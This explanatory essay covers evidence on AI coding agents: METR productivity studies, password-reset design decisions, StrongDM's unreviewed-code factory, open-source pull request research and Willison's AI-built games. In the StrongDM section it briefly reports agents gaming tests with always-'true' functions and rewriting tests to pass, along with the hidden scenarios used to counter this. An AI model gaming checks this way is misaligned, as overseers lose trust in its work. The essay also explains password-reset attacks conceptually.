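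Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Willison noted on his blog at the time that their experience with LLM tools varied, and he has long argued that these tools take a lot of practice.

This result is now mainly of historical interest. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning they failed about half of METR's test tasks of that length, and the tasks in the trial were often longer. The developers also worked in projects they knew well, where experts need the least help. The gap between what they believed and what METR measured is more useful today, because most evidence on AI and productivity is still what people believe.

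METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more, and by an estimated 4% for the new ones, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The estimates suggest a modest speed-up, but both intervals include a possible slowdown.

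METR itself calls the data an unreliable guide, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

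A few missing tasks can hide most of the effect. A developer might have nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 19.1, about half, but if the developer leaves out the tenth task, the measured saving is only 5%. METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so the real distortion was probably smaller than in this example, but it considers its estimates a likely lower bound.

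Agents also make working time harder to record. Several developers started an unrelated task while they waited for an agent to finish, and then had trouble saying how long either task had taken. METR assigned tasks one at a time, so a trial like this could easily miss the benefit of running four agents at once, as Willison does. Paying developers to work without agents also gets more expensive as agents improve. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. It could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, but developers would then no longer be doing their own work.

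### Faster work and more valuable work

Because trials have become so difficult, researchers have turned to records of what people do with agents. METR collected 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI, and METR compared this with the time its staff had spent. By this estimate, the staff were 1.5 to 13 times as fast on these tasks. The fastest person ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

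METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit. People use agents where they expect them to help, so the sessions leave out the rest of the working day. The language model's time estimates were also usually longer than the 34 human estimates METR compared them with. And when one staff member reviewed eight pull requests, work they would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time.

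The research group Epoch AI used a similar method on 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, a leading coding agent that they presumably know how to use. In the second quarter of 2026, on only 8% of the days that contributors worked, they merged changes that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI. A year earlier, the figure was 2%. Epoch AI considers its estimates of time saved an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

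Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on the question's wording, between 1.4 and 2 times for value. Speed can increase more than value when, for example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard doesn't matter much to the project.

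Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to do so. Seven people said in at least two answers that AI multiplied the value of their work by ten or more. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Looking back, the typical respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding that it slowed experienced developers down. The trial and the survey covered different people doing different work, so both could be right, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the 2026 answers.

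In April, Willison said that his 25 years of experience in judging how long software takes to build was "all completely gone". A project he would once have rejected because it would take two weeks might now take 20 minutes. Counting two weeks as 80 working hours, that is a speed-up of 240 times. But he had already decided that the result wasn't worth two weeks of his time, so he doesn't gain two weeks' worth of value by building it. He has never used some of the software he makes this way, because building it was quicker than trying it out.

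## What engineers still do

Willison admits that typing code was many people's favourite part of the job, but he expects engineers to keep the other duties he listed for Rachitsky. These are mostly decisions about what to build, which trade-offs to accept and how to keep the result fast and secure. Even a routine feature requires many of them.

### Resetting a password

Nearly every website lets people reset a forgotten password. The user enters an email address, receives a link or a code, and chooses a new password. A coding agent can build all of this, with tests, from a one-sentence request.

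| Step | What an agent can do | What someone has to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The user enters an email address | Build the form and limit repeated requests | Whether the page reveals that an address has no account |
| The site creates a secret for the email | Generate it securely and store only a scrambled copy | Whether to send a long link or a short code, and how long it works |
| The user chooses a new password | Check the secret and make sure it works only once | Whether to log the account out on every other device |
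| The user has lost access to the email account | Build whatever process the company chooses | What counts as proof of identity |

If a password-reset page reveals that an address has no account, anyone can find out whether a colleague uses a particular clinic or dating site. If it gives the same reply either way, a customer who mistyped their address waits for an email that never comes. An agent will probably give the same reply by default, which is the usual advice, but that protects nobody if the sign-up form already reveals which addresses are taken.

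A six-digit reset code is convenient for people who read email on a phone and log in on a laptop. With a million possible codes and five guesses allowed per code, an attacker who starts resets on 200,000 accounts can expect to get into one of them (200,000 × 5 / 1,000,000). An agent can do this calculation, but somebody at the company has to decide whether one stolen account is acceptable, and a bank would probably decide differently from a forum for bird photographers.

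Some mistakes are harder to notice because nobody knows there was a decision to make. To write a password reset link, the software needs the website's own address, and a convenient place to find it is the request that the user's browser has just sent. But whoever sends a request can change the address in it. An attacker could request a reset of somebody else's password and have the site email the victim a link to the attacker's server. If the victim clicks, the attacker receives the secret contained in the link and can take over the account. The usual tests would all pass because they use the correct address.

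This flaw is well known, and a good agent may well avoid it. An engineer who knows about it can also ask for a test that tries a false address, while someone who doesn't will see a password reset that works and have no reason to ask.

At a large company, even adding a button raises further questions. *"Coding is solved" misses the point* (Mastykarz, 2026) lists some of them, such as which team owns that part of the product, why nobody has built this before, and how it will affect other systems. Most of them concern the organisation more than the code. Mastykarz thinks this is why a model that feels magical on a weekend project can feel "merely helpful" at work.

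An agent can answer some of those questions if it has access to the company's records. The financial software company Ramp built its own coding agent, Inspect, and gave it six years of specifications, customer requests and plans, according to Linear's *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp’s merged PRs*. Such an agent can probably find out who owns a service, but it will have more trouble finding out why nobody built something if the reason came up in a meeting and nobody wrote it down.

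The developer Laurie Voss expects engineers to have even fewer duties in the future. In a passage that Willison quoted in September, Voss argues that the costs of reviewing, fixing and operating software are now falling, as the cost of writing it already has. That would leave engineers to find out what people want, define it precisely and make the software pleasant to use. On that view, engineers would eventually stop handling security and performance, which Willison still counts among their duties.

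### Does somebody have to read the code?

Ewerlöf thinks even coding isn't solved. *Coding is NOT solved* grants that writing code has become much cheaper, but says that most of the cost of running software at scale comes from maintenance, reliability, security and scalability. In Ewerlöf's experience, AI doesn't yet reliably produce software that works as intended, and the people who don't read the output are the most confident in it.

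The essay's main argument is that people have to understand the code because they are accountable for it. Nobody can fine or imprison an AI, so a person has to answer for the software where mistakes can lose money or kill people, and people can't be responsible for what they don't understand. Willison agrees that a person has to be accountable, and has made the same point about Claude Code's lack of a professional reputation. The claim that accountability requires understanding the code is more doubtful, because engineers have always answered for products that include other people's code, which they understood well enough to use but had never read.

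Ewerlöf says the time engineers spend understanding code should depend on how many people a failure would affect, whether it could spread, and how soon somebody would notice. Ewerlöf exempts throwaway automation when checking the results is enough, so the disagreement is partly about how much other software is like that.

Willison thinks AI reached programmers first because computers are strict, whereas Ewerlöf thinks that strictness makes coding one of the last jobs today's LLMs will take over, since nearly right code isn't enough. METR found that models do worse on work that calls for judgement, which favours Willison's view. Ewerlöf's point that the agent loop runs until most errors are "solved or hidden" is still a useful warning.

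The best reply to Ewerlöf is that reading code is only one way to find errors, and often a poor one. A tired reviewer can miss a flaw in a thousand-line change, while tests check the same behaviour every time. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs, finds crashes that few readers would predict. Engineers can also run new code alongside the old version, log what both do, and compare the results before anyone depends on the new one.

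Ramp's chief technology officer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, describes such a trial in Anthropic's *Office Hours*. When he got access to Fable, he looked for a large piece of code that it could write and he could check by experiment instead of reading. He chose part of the company's testing system, where a fault wouldn't reach customers. The new code ran "in shadow" for a few weeks and was consistently faster than the existing version. He is now looking for more places where he knows the worst a bug could do.

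In August, Willison (2026) quoted the programmer Paul Dix on a bigger example. AI wrote a million lines of code, then refined them over a couple of months into a program that runs reliably on millions of developers' machines. The job was to move existing software from one programming language to another, so the old version defined the correct behaviour. Dix thinks dwelling on that understates the achievement, because anyone who can build a system for verifying software can get similar results. But that system is much harder to build for a new feature. A company deciding what proof of identity to accept from a customer who has lost their email account can't find the answer in an earlier program.

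Tests also can't show whether the next engineer can change the code. PostHog, which makes tools for analysing how people use software, has more confidence in agents' work because it relies on a quarter of a million Python tests for its backend. Yet PostHog's *10,000 PRs a month is easy* warns that "safety is not quality". The company also watches the size of pull requests, because people stop reviewing them carefully past a certain length.

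Willison's own practice has moved away from Ewerlöf's. In May he admitted that vibe coding and agentic engineering were converging in his work, and that he felt some guilt about putting unread code into production. He also noticed that he could no longer learn much about a project from its tests and documentation. In half an hour, he can produce a project with a hundred commits, a beautiful introduction and thorough tests, and it looks identical to one that somebody made with great care. He can't tell the difference even when the project is his own.

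Willison now looks for evidence that somebody has used the software. He values two weeks of daily use by its maker more than polished documentation. Before a big company buys a customer management system, he would want at least two other giant companies to have used it for six months. Use exposes problems that no one thought to test for, though the early users suffer from them. It might not expose the altered reset link for years, because ordinary users don't attack the site.

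### StrongDM's dark factory

StrongDM, whose software controls who can use a company's systems, is at the opposite extreme from Ewerlöf. Its three-person AI team, founded in July 2025, forbids people to write or review code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), who leads the team, describes how it tries to make this safe.

Ordinary tests were the first check to fail, because agents found shortcuts, such as a function that always returns "true". If a function should decide whether an employee may open a file, and the tests only try employees who may, always returning "true" passes all of them. An agent that can see the tests can also rewrite them to match its code.

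The team replaced these tests with scenarios, each describing what a user wants to do from beginning to end. It often stores them outside the codebase so that the AI writing the code can't see them. An LLM judges each run, and the team tracks "satisfaction", the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

Running scenarios against real services would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so agents built working imitations of Okta (which manages employees' logins), Jira, Slack and three Google products. Simulated employees join the imitation Slack and ask for access to other systems. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures it could never safely cause in the real services.

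An imitation could share a mistake with the product it tests if agents misread the same documentation for both. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, aimed to make each one fully compatible with the popular code libraries that programmers already use with the real service (Willison, 2026, *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*). Those libraries came from outside the team, so they provide an independent check.

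Many runs can give strong evidence about the situations they cover. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand (3 divided by the number of runs). That confidence doesn't extend to other situations, and attackers will look for those. A password reset with the altered-link flaw would pass every run unless a scenario included someone sending a false address. StrongDM's engineers therefore still have the duties on Willison's list. They carry them out when they write specifications and choose scenarios, and nobody later reads the code to catch what they forgot.

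This is why the choice of product surprised people. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that a company building security infrastructure now treats human review as "an obstacle, not a safeguard". Willison also says security software is the last thing he would expect people to build from unreviewed LLM code.

There is little public evidence of how well this approach has worked. Willison saw working demonstrations when he visited in October 2025, a month before the release of the models he credits with making agents dependable. The team has since released a storage system for AI conversations, with about 32,000 lines of code that outsiders can inspect. It also published a coding agent as three documents with no code, and told readers to give them to their own agents. McCarthy's account shows that a small team can build substantial software this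 way. But it does not show how safe the software is, because it includes no defect count and no comparison with a team that reads its code.

The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer has room for improvement. That comes to about $20,000 a month per engineer, and Willison finds the idea far less interesting at that price. A $200-a-month subscription is enough for him, though he doesn't run simulated testers around the clock.

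OpenAI has taken a less extreme approach with its advertising product for ChatGPT. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports a talk in which OpenAI's Brian Yang said that Codex agents built the product without any human-written code. OpenAI used several layers of testing, kept agents in sandboxes (closed environments that limit the damage they can do), and still reviewed pull requests in batches. Yang warned about sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents, and advised other companies to adopt the method gradually.

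### How agents' code fares in real projects

Open-source projects give a broader picture because anyone can see which pull requests their maintainers accept and what happens afterwards. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests that five coding agents and a matched group of people submitted to 2,807 GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025.

Maintainers reverted 6.1% of the changes from Codex, about half the rate for changes by people. Agents' code was also less likely to contain a "security smell", a pattern that often signals a weakness, such as a password written directly into the program. The odds ratio was 0.63, so if 10% of the human pull requests contained a smell, about 6.5% of the agents' would.

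These results are hard to reconcile with Ewerlöf's view that LLMs can't write decent code, especially as the data end before the November 2025 models. But they don't show that agents write safer software overall. The smells are simple patterns that a program can search for, and the altered reset link might not match any of them. A low revert rate could be partly because people gave Codex easier jobs or haven't noticed the faults yet. Among the agents, Copilot's pull requests received the most requests for changes, and Claude Code's waited longest for a person to look at them, with a median of 12.6 hours.

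Studies of how often maintainers accept Claude Code's work are less favourable. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), in its survey of earlier research, reports that Watanabe and colleagues compared Claude Code's pull requests with human ones from the same authors and projects, and found that maintainers merged the agent's less often. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an earlier study by Watanabe and colleagues, which found that maintainers merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but nearly half only after a person had revised them. In those cases an engineer still did some of the coding, or at least decided what was wrong with the code.

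Pull requests can be rejected for reasons other than bad code. Ehsani and colleagues annotated rejected agent pull requests by hand and found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or builds or tests failed. Another team inspected 717 closed pull requests from agents and found no visible reason for 33% of the rejections. In 2014, before coding agents were in use, Gousios and colleagues studied 659,501 pull requests and found that an author's history with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. A study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents found that a merge is weak evidence of the quality of the resulting code.

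The evidence conflicts on whether coding agents make code harder to maintain. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites research linking agents to more complex code, which is harder to change later. But in a case study of one project, Li and colleagues found that agents' pull requests changed the code's complexity less often than people's did. Both findings could be true if agents add complexity rarely but in large amounts, or if that project was unusual.

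More recent figures come from Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software. It averaged about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026 it had 32, or 1.7 times as many, but it merged about 2.5 times as many pull requests, so incidents per pull request fell by roughly 30%. In the second quarter incidents rose to 53, or 2.9 times the 2024 level, while pull requests stayed roughly flat after adjusting for unusual weeks. Incidents per pull request were then about 15% higher than in 2024.

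Two quarters at one company aren't enough to establish whether agents make software less reliable, and Honeycomb's incidents may have had other causes. But even at a constant failure rate, customers would get worse service because the number of failures would grow with output. Honeycomb says its outages have had less impact because it had already put barriers between components, restricted access and added switches for turning off new features. Engineers had to design those protections, and Honeycomb advises other companies to build them before increasing their use of AI.

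Reviewing code has not sped up as much as writing it. GitHub explains in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that it introduced limits on pull requests because they are easier than ever to create but take a person about as long as ever to review. GitLab, which runs a similar service, reports in *Non-Linear Productivity* that review, along with planning how to release and undo a change, now takes more effort than writing the code.

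### Software made by non-engineers

Willison doubts that non-specialists can make software fit for other people to use, but some companies already let them try. manager.dev's *When non-devs open PRs* reports figures from Linear, a tool that teams use to plan software work. Until June 2025, 1–3% of product managers and designers had attached a pull request to a task assigned to them. By June 2026 the share was 8–10%, and the real share is higher because many people don't attach their pull requests.

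Ramp has gone further than most. Its agent, Inspect, wrote about 75% of the pull requests the company merged in May 2026, up from about 30% soon after the agent launched in November 2025, according to Port's *Inside Ramp's software factory*. A ZenML case study describes people outside engineering using Inspect to ship small features and adjust the product's look without taking up engineers' time.

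Their work still depends on what engineers do before and after it. Before a designer types anything, Inspect has a private copy of Ramp's systems to work in and a read-only database from which Ramp has removed sensitive information. Ramp's security team set up the agent's network access and keys. Once the agent finishes, a second AI model reviews the pull request, and then a person does. According to ZenML, many of Inspect's changes are merged with no other human intervention. In Linear's example, a designer builds most of a new dashboard and then hands it to an engineer to release.

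The people making these changes are also extending a product that engineers designed. Engineers had already decided how customers log in and how money moves. Ramp's experience shows that non-engineers can make useful changes within those limits, but not that they could have set the limits themselves. Port also points out that the share of pull requests doesn't measure quality or how much work it takes to review them. Ramp's published metrics cover output, sessions and costs, so readers can't compare the faults in non-engineers' changes with those in engineers'.

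Tools for colleagues are a better challenge to Willison's doubt. Ramp's Glass gives non-technical staff a coding agent without showing them the code. Employees can turn a task they have automated into a "skill", a set of written instructions that others can install, and they have shared more than 350. Some probably meet his test of being good for other people to use. But the audience is small, the makers can talk to their users, and Ramp reviews the skills the way it reviews code.

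At Intercom, which makes customer service software, more than 1,000 people use Claude Code each week, including staff in sales, marketing and finance. According to the notes to an interview on the Ruby on Rails podcast, the company is automating code review and the approval of pull requests. If that works, reviewing code, one of engineers' two contributions at Ramp, could take less of their time. The other, building tools and making them safe, is still visible at Intercom, where non-engineers are the biggest users of a tool that lets Claude query live data.

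To refute Willison, non-specialists would have to build a product of their own that many strangers rely on, and run it securely for a year or two. He doesn't rule this out, but he thinks his conversations with agents would be "moon language" to most people. He also doubts that many non-specialists want the job. In May he quoted the political commentator Matthew Yglesias, who had decided after five months that he didn't want to vibe code and would rather pay professional software companies to use AI for him. Willison agreed, saying he could probably fix his own plumbing after enough YouTube videos but would rather hire a plumber.

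## Games, and software that is cheap to build

Willison's games are a better guide to what coding agents can do for other people than his usual web projects, where he is an expert. In *Battle Drones*, Willison (2026) writes that he knows almost nothing about game development, and that this makes it a good field for trying out agents because his engineering experience affects the result less. He also vibe coded the games in the strict sense, without looking at the code. Passing a programmer's tests doesn't guarantee that a game is fun.

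### From the raccoon heist to Battle Drones

In 2022, Willison tweeted a pitch for a game about raccoon burglars, written by the language model GPT-3, and a fake screenshot from an image generator. On the tweet's fourth anniversary, he gave both to Claude Fable 5 and told it to build the game, make sure it was fun, and not ask him for any design decisions (Willison, 2026, *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5*).

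The agent played the game in a browser, took screenshots and fixed problems it found, such as a raccoon that disappeared on phone-sized screens. The finished game had flashlight beams, sneaky jazz and, from the third night, a guard dog that hunted by smell. It was also easy and boring, because a player could collect every item and then have nothing to do until dawn. The pitch was for a team of thieves, but the other two raccoons only stood next to the dumpster.

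Two days later Willison gave the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which worked for 52 minutes and would have cost him $23.28 without a subscription. Willison (2026) describes the resulting game in *Moonlight & Mayhem*. The player rescues two crewmates in a museum, and the three stack on top of each other to steal a golden sardine. Each raccoon had a giant eyeball floating over its head, which the agent missed when it reviewed screenshots. Willison thought this game was much better, but still dull after the first 90 seconds.

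He concluded that only people could make a game fun, and he was somewhat relieved. On 25 September, three days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, he used the point in a conference talk to reassure the audience that humans still had a role.

In July, Willison used Fable 5 to start building Battle Drones, a strategy game in the style of *Command & Conquer*, a 1995 game he remembers fondly. Two robot armies gather scrap, build units and fight over territory. In October he asked Opus 5.5 to "massively improve" it, including the gameplay. It began to look like a real game, but he still got bored quickly. He told someone over dinner that agents couldn't make a game fun, then decided to give the model a proper chance to do it. From his phone, he told it the game wasn't fun enough yet and added "Make it a LOT more fun." This time he used Ultracode, a Claude Code mode in which a script coordinates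 many agents at once. The agents worked for about 12 hours, and the next day he found the game deeply entertaining.

| Game | Model | Request | Willison's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon Heist (August) | Claude Fable 5 | One long prompt, including "make sure the game is fun" | Boring |
| Moonlight & Mayhem (August) | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | The same prompt | Better, but soon dull |
| Battle Drones, version 3 (October) | Claude Opus 5.5 | "Massively improve this game" | Looks good, soon boring |
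| Battle Drones, version 4 (October) | Claude Opus 5.5 with Ultracode | "Make it a LOT more fun" | Deeply entertaining |
| Tree Appreciator (October) | Claude Opus 5.5 | One short prompt asking for "both fun and beautiful" | Delightful |

Neither the new model nor asking for fun can be the whole explanation. An earlier attempt to improve the gameplay of Battle Drones with Opus 5.5 hadn't made it fun, and Willison had already asked for fun in August. He changed both the prompt and the mode between versions 3 and 4, so nobody can tell which mattered more.

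Tree Appreciator is better evidence that the model has improved. It is a game about spotting the differences between two trees. Willison made it in the ordinary Claude app, with no earlier version to improve and no follow-up prompts. But he reports that Claude worked on it for 3 hours and 7 minutes. Both successes most likely came from a better model that also had hours to work.

He came closest to a controlled comparison when he gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro the same opening prompts he had given Claude for Emberwick, a fantasy role-playing game whose story takes about 15 minutes. GPT-6 Pro's game looked great but didn't play nearly as well. The comparison favours Claude, though, because he had played through its version repeatedly and asked for corrections. For example, characters kept turning up in the wrong place to complete a quest because another part of the story had moved them.

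### How an agent playtests a game

A strategy game is a set of rules containing numbers, such as a tank's price, speed and damage. Battle Drones already had computer opponents that could play each other, with personalities such as Rush and Air Swarm. An agent can therefore run many matches unattended, record who won and how long each match took, change a number or a rule, and run them again. Agents ordinarily work in the same loop, but with tests instead of matches. Two people would need 300 hours to play 1,200 matches of 15 minutes each.

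In the release notes, Claude reports results from 1,200 such matches. Under the old rules, 14% of matches had no winner after 25 minutes, compared with 0.9% under the new ones. Comebacks, in which the winner had at some point been at least 800 scrap behind, rose from 24% to 46% of wins. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. If Claude split the matches evenly between the old and new rules, the margin of error on each percentage would be about 4 points or less. The new rules draw the armies into the middle of the map and give the losing side a way to recover, so fewer matches should stall with both sides in their bases.

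These numbers measure things that often go with fun, but an agent could improve them while ruining the game. For example, if the program ended every match after ten minutes with a coin toss, nothing the players did would affect the result. Both measures would still look excellent, because no match would be undecided at 25 minutes and a side that had fallen far behind would win half the time.

Simulated players also can't show whether a game is boring or its sounds are unpleasant. Willison wanted people to play each other on two nearby phones without a server, so Claude had the phones exchange data through high-pitched sounds. Claude first built a tool to measure how much data the sounds could carry, and the mode worked well between Willison's own devices. When he played it with his wife, Natalie, the noise gave her a bad headache, though he had just written that the worst a game could do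 was have a bug. He added a warning and had Claude build an online version instead, which costs him at most $2.19 a month.

Simulated matches reveal some problems only if somebody thinks to look for them. Willison noticed that the computer opponents rarely used the infantry and troop-carrying aircraft he had recently added, because there was little reason to. So he designed an island map with valuable relay stations that only infantry flown in by aircraft can capture. He thinks it is the most fun map in the game. An agent could easily have counted how often each unit appeared, but Willison decided that the count mattered and what to do about it.

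Another hobbyist, Elmer Yglesias (2026), made a circus game called *The Great Trapeze* in about three hours and 25 to 30 rounds of changes. The first playable version took half an hour, and adjusting the swings, jumps and gravity took another 75 minutes. Most of the total time went into tuning, testing and deciding what felt fun. In Battle Drones, by contrast, the agents did much of the tuning and testing.

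Willison writes that Opus 5.5 was the first model he had used that appeared to understand fun, but he was the only judge. He had made all the games himself, already loved the genre of the most important one, and knew which version was new. At two conferences, people showed him other games that he found worthwhile. He says he hasn't done an exhaustive study. A fairer test would be to give strangers versions 3 and 4 without saying which was which, and count how many chose to start a second match. Anyone could try this, because Willison has kept the old versions online.

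### 3D models written as code

Willison's third inflection point covers 3D modelling and music as well as game design. Claude can write code that describes shapes, though it can't generate images the way an image model does. The guard dog in Raccoon Heist is a sphere stretched into a body, a smaller sphere for the head, four cylinders for legs and a ring for the collar, each with a size, a colour and a position. The shapes look like a dog only if the model chooses those numbers well, and bad choices can produce errors such as an eyeball floating over a raccoon. Willison thinks the leading models became really good at this within about four months.

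The code usually relies on Three.js, a free library for showing 3D graphics in a web browser. Rachitsky's show notes promise listeners a one-line prompt for a first game, and Willison's October essay on making games supplies one:

> Build a mobile-friendly three.js game where...

The reader completes the sentence, as Willison did with "a mouse has to hide from a cat". An ordinary chatbot is enough to start with, and he recommends switching to a coding agent once the idea proves worthwhile. Browser games run on phones without installation, and a free service can host them because they are only files. He suggests asking for "a LOT more fun" if the result is dull.

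Hugging Face's *VibeGame*, which compares several ways of making games with AI, supports the choice of library. The model performed best by far with web libraries, probably because models have seen so much web code in training. The drawback was having to build a basic game engine before the game.

The episode's index adds "Robot Love" to this advice. Natalie, not a model, came up with this optional rule for Battle Drones. If two enemy giant robots get close to each other, they fall in love and the match ends in a draw. Willison thinks the hard part is now coming up with novel and delightful ideas.

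He also sees a connection with robots. In his essay on the inflection points, he calls 3D spatial awareness crucial for robots that use language models with vision, though he doesn't know whether AI companies' work on robots improved the 3D modelling or the other way round. The episode's index contains a further suggestion, "Maybe robots don't need world models". A world model is an AI system that predicts how a scene will change, such as what happens to a cup when a robot's hand pushes it. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li takes the opposite view. Rachitsky links to her earlier appearance on the podcast, whose title includes the phrase "why world models are next".

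Games are weak evidence on this question. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt to game AI from rough color blocks* points out that a model has to know how a snowboard slides over snow, because the prompt doesn't explain it. But in a game, the code determines how the snowboard slides, and the result only has to convince the player. A robot has to handle the friction of real objects, and mistakes such as dropping a cup have real consequences.

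### The dispute over AI in games

Willison says the indie games scene, made up of small studios and solo developers, is in a "full-blown culture war" over AI-assisted programming. He cites an IGN report on players who complained that Steam Next Fest, an online showcase of upcoming games, was full of "slop" and asked for a filter to hide games made with AI. The older meaning of "AI" in games has also become awkward to use. Tarn Adams, who co-created *Dwarf Fortress*, jokes that he can no longer talk about dwarf AI and has to call it "dwarf behavior".

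Felix Nolan makes the main artistic objection in a video that Willison quoted in November 2025. Nolan describes opening a chest in a huge game world and finding harvested organs. In a game whose makers cared, the organs would be a clue to a story, but a program had generated them and they meant nothing. Nolan thinks a huge world is worth exploring only if everything in it "was made by someone for a reason".

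Willison's pumpkin-farming game, Quarter Sun Cove, is a good test of this argument. The idea is personal, since his home town holds an annual pumpkin festival, and he wanted to avoid imitating an existing game. But he also told Claude to "surprise and delight the user frequently", and it added mischievous raccoons, a wandering goat and seals that roll their pumpkins back into the ocean. A player who knows that nobody put the goat there for a reason may enjoy it but has no cause to wonder what it means.

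Emberwick is evidence against Nolan's view. Willison contributed little more than a fantasy village and a troll asleep in a cave, and the model produced the plot, characters, dialogue and music. He played it to the end and was embarrassed to find that it moved him. He is only one player, and hardly a hostile one, but he knew exactly how the story had been made.

The other main objection concerns jobs. In 2023, Willison linked to a post by an artist who made graphics for mobile games. An image generator had cut the time needed to make characters from several weeks to two or three days. The artist had felt safe because their work was slightly better than other people's, but they had now lost that advantage and the part of the job they loved.

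The programmer John Carmack, who co-created *Doom*, answered this kind of complaint in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted. Carmack expects AI tools to let small teams do more and bring in new kinds of creators, while dedicated teams still make the best games. He doesn't know whether there will be more jobs or fewer. Games could follow farming, where machines let a tiny fraction of the old workforce feed everyone, or social media, where many people found new ways to earn a living. Either way, he thinks refusing to use the tools is a losing strategy. This may be good advice for a studio, but the artist did use the tool, so it offers them little comfort.

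*Fable Fantasy*, a hobbyist's account of making games with AI, tries to separate two cases. In one, a big company puts machine-made art and writing into a commercial game and passes it off as craft. In the other, someone who couldn't otherwise have made a game uses AI to build all of it. The essay accepts that players want work made by people, citing *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, which won game of the year at the 2025 Game Awards and was made by a studio of about 33 people. Willison's games belong to the second case. He doesn't plan to enter them in traditional competitions, because he doesn't feel he has earned the right.

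A filter would let players decide for themselves, but someone has to define what it hides. Including AI-written code would probably hide a large share of new games, since developers in the JetBrains survey said they wrote only 27% of their code without AI. A filter for only generated images and audio files could miss Battle Drones, which has no audio files and whose 3D models are code.

### The default moat

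"The default moat is gone", according to another entry in the episode's index. A moat is whatever keeps competitors from copying a product. The default one was the time it took to build software, which protected a company without any planning because competitors had to spend months writing their own.

Suppose a new product gains 50 customers a week. It will have 1,300 customers by the time a copy appears if a rival needs six months to build one, but only 50 if the rival needs a week. Once the copy is out, the company that finds customers faster wins, whichever of them had the idea. This is probably the best argument for the claim in the show notes that every engineer now needs a co-founder who does marketing.

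Willison has lost a smaller competitive advantage of his own. Throughout his career, he stood out because he could bring a working prototype to a meeting, but in April he said, "Anyone can do what I could do."

Copying has become easier. The day after Willison released Battle Drones, Gabriel Turpin published a version set in a steampunk France of about 1900, with new models, new music and an animated introduction. Turpin started from code that Willison had given away, but keeping code secret offers less protection than it did. The game developer Popcar describes a wave of people using AI to decompile old games, turning the finished programs back into code that people can read and change. This helps preserve games that no longer run on modern machines. Popcar fears that companies will do the same to their competitors' software and that nobody can stop them. Copyright law can still stop them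 in many cases, though a lawsuit takes much longer than the copying.

The experience of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, suggests that a copy may not be worth much by itself. Agents rewrote curl's 185,000 lines in another programming language in a little over three weeks. Willison quotes curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, who counted more than 200 bugs and a few security vulnerabilities that his team fixed in the original in the meantime. None of the rewrites had those fixes. Agents could copy them too, since curl's code is public, but somebody has to keep paying for that and checking the results, and users have little reason to switch to a program that is always slightly behind.

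A product's users also provide data that a rival doesn't have. Spawn is an online game that players change by typing requests, and agents develop it with little human help. About 60% of the work starts from an error, a bug report, something odd in the logs or a feature request, and a copy with no players would get almost none of these. A copy would also need money, because Spawn is cheap to develop only in the sense that it needs few people. Jacob Sansbury, who describes the project, says it spends more than $3 million a month on tokens, or 30 times its payroll, which implies a monthly payroll of about $100,000.

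Attention is scarce because people have no more hours in the day than before. Willison's collection of small vibe-coded tools has reached 244. He quotes Matt Webb, who compares releasing a small app to posting on a blog, and most blog posts have few readers.

It is less clear how much AI has increased the total supply of software. *A Vibe Check on Vibe Coding* says that the number of new games on Steam, the largest store for PC games, breaks records every year, because people have long wanted to make games and the barriers have been falling for two decades. Another record in 2026 would therefore be little evidence of AI's effect unless the number rose faster than before. Many vibe-coded games would not appear in that count anyway, including Willison's, which are on his own web pages.

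AI also causes problems for marketing. It writes sales pitches as easily as code, and Jack Despain Zhou complains that people with serious credentials send him pitches that all sound like Claude. Free trials, a traditional way to win users, have become riskier for companies that pay an AI provider every time someone uses their product. Claire Vo, who runs ChatPRD, a tool for product managers, is ending its free trials because she found people cycling through them to get AI they could use or resell. One group was using her agent to build maps for *Roblox* and *Fortnite*.

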